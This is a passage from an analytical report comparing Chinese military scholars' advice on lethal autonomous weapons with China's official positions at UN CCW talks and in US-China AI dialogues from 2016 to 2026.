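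The two governments, as distinct from their militaries, have talked about AI. President Biden and President Xi endorsed an official dialogue in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about its agenda and results. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

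Members of the unofficial dialogue take some pride in that statement. Brookings had reported seven months earlier that the two teams shared this view, so the experts reached it first. But the governments had also negotiated for a year, as CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) points out, and could have reached it on their own. The principle is not among the agreed points Allen listed in 2020. The teams may have adopted it while Zhu was project lead, but no published account credits him with it.

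The statement covers only the final decision and does not rule out AI elsewhere in nuclear forces. Sun wrote in the 2026 report that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He also advised the two countries to build on shared principles first and not rush into substantive military talks.

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. In September, Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China still had not publicly set out its own agenda.

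The first session took place that month as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned another round for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also promised faster work on military crisis communications. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

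After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, a topic closer to the NUDT scholars' subject. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him speaking more narrowly of "major military actions", so the agreement's scope is uncertain. A rule that a person must approve the start of an operation would still let autonomous weapons choose individual targets once it had begun. The leaders have now gone well beyond the refusals that Allen described in 2022. But a finance minister announced the agreement, and trade officials provided the setting for the first AI session, so it remains unclear whether the PLA has become more willing to discuss its weapons.

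## How the scholars' advice compares with China's position at the UN talks

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would affect few weapons anyone is likely to build. In their 2020 article, Long and Xu advised Beijing on how to take part in the UN talks. Most of their advice repeated positions China had already taken. They went further than the government on verification, and they were more open about the national interests behind a narrow definition.

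### China's papers from 2016 to 2022

China backed a treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as early as December 2016. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes a paper from that month in which China supported a binding protocol on their use, modelled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. China left this out of its next paper, in April 2018, and referred only to general legal norms. The 2018 paper attributes five features to LAWS:

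- **Lethality.** The weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

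An army would have little use for a weapon that it could not stop and that might attack its own troops. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. If a ban covered only weapons with all five features, it would add very little to existing law.

On 13 April 2018, a few days after releasing the paper, the Chinese delegation did call for a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) said this was the first time it had heard China do so, and added China to its list of countries in favour of a ban, which then numbered 26. China told the campaigners that it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. States could still develop and stockpile them, and might be tempted to use them in a war they were losing.

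China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the country's next major paper, a set of proposals on military AI, to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, called it China's first position paper on regulating military AI. According to China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), the paper aimed to keep AI from becoming a new field for an arms race. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed it as "gibberish". That is harsh, since the paper dealt with military AI in general, but the paper did not specify which weapons China would give up.

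China gave a more specific answer in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The paper defines unacceptable weapons as having all five of the 2018 features, in nearly the same words. China suggested that states could ban them with a legal instrument like the blinding-laser protocol, which brought a binding ban back into its written position. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must follow humanitarian law.

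For acceptable weapons, China wanted each country to choose its own rules. It recommended training for developers and users, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and international exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops. It also wanted the discussion to exclude autonomy that plays no part in killing, such as a reconnaissance drone's.

Seven European states, including France and Germany, suggested a two-category division similar to China's that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. They would have outlawed lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Their ban would have covered more than China's, because a weapon could fit that description without being indiscriminate or able to learn.

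### Statements since 2024 and the 2026 review conference

China has since made its support for a treaty conditional. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), quotes a 2024 statement that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", which he takes to mean once states agree on definitions and on what the rules should cover. China repeated the condition at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. States have argued about definitions for over a decade, and because the CCW works by consensus, China could itself keep the condition from being met.

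In November 2025, 156 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) described the CCW as "the most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS and called for substantive progress as soon as possible. It has more on clearing landmines than on autonomous weapons and does not mention the 2022 categories. However, Mako found that China had kept the same five-feature threshold throughout the 2025 expert talks.

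The Group of Governmental Experts finished its work on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it agreed on elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. When the Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November the states promised only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and left its legal status undecided. They gave themselves until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

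Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the result and does not mention China. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one. This second-hand account does not give China's terms, but it fits what China has written since 2016. It is weak evidence of what China would sign, because with Russia determined to block negotiations, China could support a protocol without having to accept one soon.

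### Long and Xu's advice to Beijing

Long and Xu advised China to define LAWS narrowly, as it had already done in 2018. They also advised it to support a CCW protocol, which it had done first in 2016 and again when its delegation called for a ban in April 2018.

The scholars' advice to protect civilian AI also matched a position China had already taken. In 2018 China opposed starting from assumptions that "may impede the development of AI technology". The concern is reasonable, because military and civilian software overlap. In 2022 China argued similarly that general prohibitions might undermine countries' right to use such technology peacefully.

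Long and Xu also wanted China to refuse to give machines life-and-death decisions. Taken literally, this principle is stricter than official policy, because it would rule out a drone that chooses and attacks a group of soldiers while its operator only watches. China could accept such a drone under its 2022 categories if the operator could stop it and the attack was lawful. But the ban Long and Xu proposed would also permit weapons that work under supervision, so in practice their position was much closer to the government's than the principle suggests.

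Finally, the scholars advised China to keep developing military AI in case the talks failed. The government makes the same point more diplomatically. In 2022 it wrote of "legitimate defense development", but also urged countries to restrain their own research. If every country acts on the understandable fear of falling behind rivals, each will have more weapons to give up by the time a treaty is ready, and will be less willing to sign.

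Long and Xu went beyond official policy on binding verification. China's 2022 proposals leave the regulation of acceptable weapons to each government and do not provide for inspections. The ban that China requested in 2018 would also be hard to verify because it covered only use. States could still own the weapons, so inspectors could establish a violation only after someone used one. Long and Xu also wanted better legal reviews of new weapons. China must carry out such reviews as a party to Additional Protocol I, but Mako writes that the country reveals very little about them.

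Long and Xu seem to have anticipated the government in one respect. They proposed a selective ban in 2020, two years before China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. They also suggested banning weapons that target people and tolerating those that target objects. In 2022 China asked the expert group to distinguish "anti-personnel" from "anti-equipment" weapons, though it didn't propose banning either kind.

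The dates do not show that officials took these ideas from Long and Xu. China published its five features and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2018, so much of the 2022 scheme is older than their article. Scharre had already suggested treating anti-personnel weapons differently, and Chinese diplomats could have read him too. The European proposal also shows that a two-part scheme appealed to governments with no connection to NUDT.

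### Broad and narrow definitions

Long and Xu are less consistent on the definition of LAWS. They praise the broad definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but advise China to use a narrow one, partly because it would exclude existing weapons and serve China's national interests. The ICRC sees the inclusion of existing weapons as an advantage.

The two positions are compatible if states use the broad definition to decide which weapons to examine and the narrow one to decide which to ban. The ICRC did not propose its definition as a list of weapons to prohibit. China's 2022 paper comes close to this approach, discussing autonomous weapons in general and then singling out a small group for prohibition. But Long and Xu's appeal to national interest explains only why China would prefer to keep the weapons they would exempt from a ban, not why those weapons are safe or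 lawful.

Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield, picks out an enemy radar by itself and dives onto it, but an operator can call it back at any point before it hits. The drone is still an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because it can select and attack a target without anyone's help.

An anti-radar weapon that its operator can recall is not a lethal autonomous weapon system under the five features China listed in 2018. It carries a warhead, so it is lethal, and it may count as autonomous if nobody intervenes during the mission. But it lacks at least three of the features, because an operator can stop it, it attacks only radars, and it does not learn new abilities. Under China's 2022 categories it is acceptable, as long as the recall works and the attack follows humanitarian law. The operator would still have to consider, for instance, whether the radar was next to a hospital.

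Now suppose the enemy jams the radio link, which is likely near an air-defence site. The operator can no longer recall the drone.

| Standard | Recall works | Enemy jams the recall link |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2016 | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
| China, 2018 | Not a LAWS | Not a LAWS |
| China, 2022 | Acceptable if used lawfully | Neither unacceptable nor acceptable |

China's 2022 scheme has no rule for the jammed drone. The drone doesn't count as "unacceptable", because it is still not indiscriminate and still cannot learn, but people can no longer suspend it, so it doesn't count as "acceptable" either. Engineers could keep it under control by programming it to fly home whenever it lost contact, but it would then lose its resistance to jamming.

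Long and Xu's proposals conflict over a similar weapon, an anti-radar drone built without any means of recall. Their proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons would prohibit it, but their suggestion to tolerate weapons that attack objects would allow it. A treaty that used both ideas would have to specify which takes priority.

### The military project behind the article

Long and Xu note that their article came out of a 2018 project of the military's Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles the PLA's relations with foreign armed forces. This is evidence that a part of the PLA with a practical interest in international talks supported research on the subject. It may also explain why the article advises Beijing on how to participate, since the office would presumably want to know what China should do. Long and Xu also had reason to be careful about contradicting the office.

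The note does not show that the office chose the conclusions or agreed with them. A military office can pay for a study and then ignore it. The note also does not show that China's diplomats in Geneva read the work.

It also makes the article's publication date a poor guide to when officials first saw its ideas, because Long and Xu may have given the office a report well before 2020. But the project dates from the same year as China's five features and its call for a ban, so Long and Xu may equally have been explaining a policy that officials had already settled. Only the project's internal papers could show whether the advice or the policy came first.

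### Whether China's position is deliberately ambiguous

Kania argued in 2018 that China's position was strategically ambiguous, which let the government side with supporters of a ban while leaving the PLA free to develop the weapons. On the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The competition was formally consistent with the proposed ban, because China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons and a swarm that people could shut down would not have all five features. In 2020 Kania described significant Chinese investment in robotics and swarming but found it difficult to judge how advanced the resulting weapons were.

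She also found that the PLA used a broader definition at home. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that distinguishes its targets would fall outside China's definition of LAWS. Kania pointed to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", which means using law to restrict an opponent, and suggested that China might hope to pressure democracies, whose militaries are more exposed to public opinion.

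This evidence shows that China's position leaves the PLA a great deal of freedom, but it is weaker evidence that officials intended this. Kania herself allowed that the diplomats and the military might simply disagree. She also doubted that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, because its commanders value central control and hesitate to give even their own subordinates much independence. China's insistence on human control may therefore be partly sincere. Mako adds that other major powers also reveal little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

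Long and Xu's article gives the critics some support. The two PLA university scholars recommended a narrow definition partly because it served national interests, and they recommended supporting a treaty while continuing to develop weapons. This is close to the strategy Kania had described. But Long and Xu did not write China's UN papers, and the government may have had different reasons for its position.

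China replies that a ban has to be workable. In 2022 it argued that if the talks covered too many technologies, disagreements would multiply and states might achieve nothing. It also wanted to balance humanitarian concerns against each country's "legitimate defense" needs. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the Chinese delegates researchers interviewed did not think their definition was narrow. They expected that rapid progress would soon make weapons without any human oversight possible, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

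The delegates' reply is partly convincing, because a modest treaty that the great powers sign may protect more people than an ambitious one they reject. The blinding-laser protocol is a good precedent for banning one kind of weapon without banning related ones. But the reply addresses only human oversight. A weapon with no human oversight would still fall outside China's ban if it could distinguish its targets or could not learn.

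The five features would also be hard to apply. To decide whether a weapon has developed "in a degree exceeding human expectations", states would have to agree on whose expectations count and how to measure them. China acknowledged part of this problem in 2022, when it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It could have proposed such criteria in a new working paper, but according to Mako's Lieber Institute article, it had not submitted one to the expert group as of early 2026.
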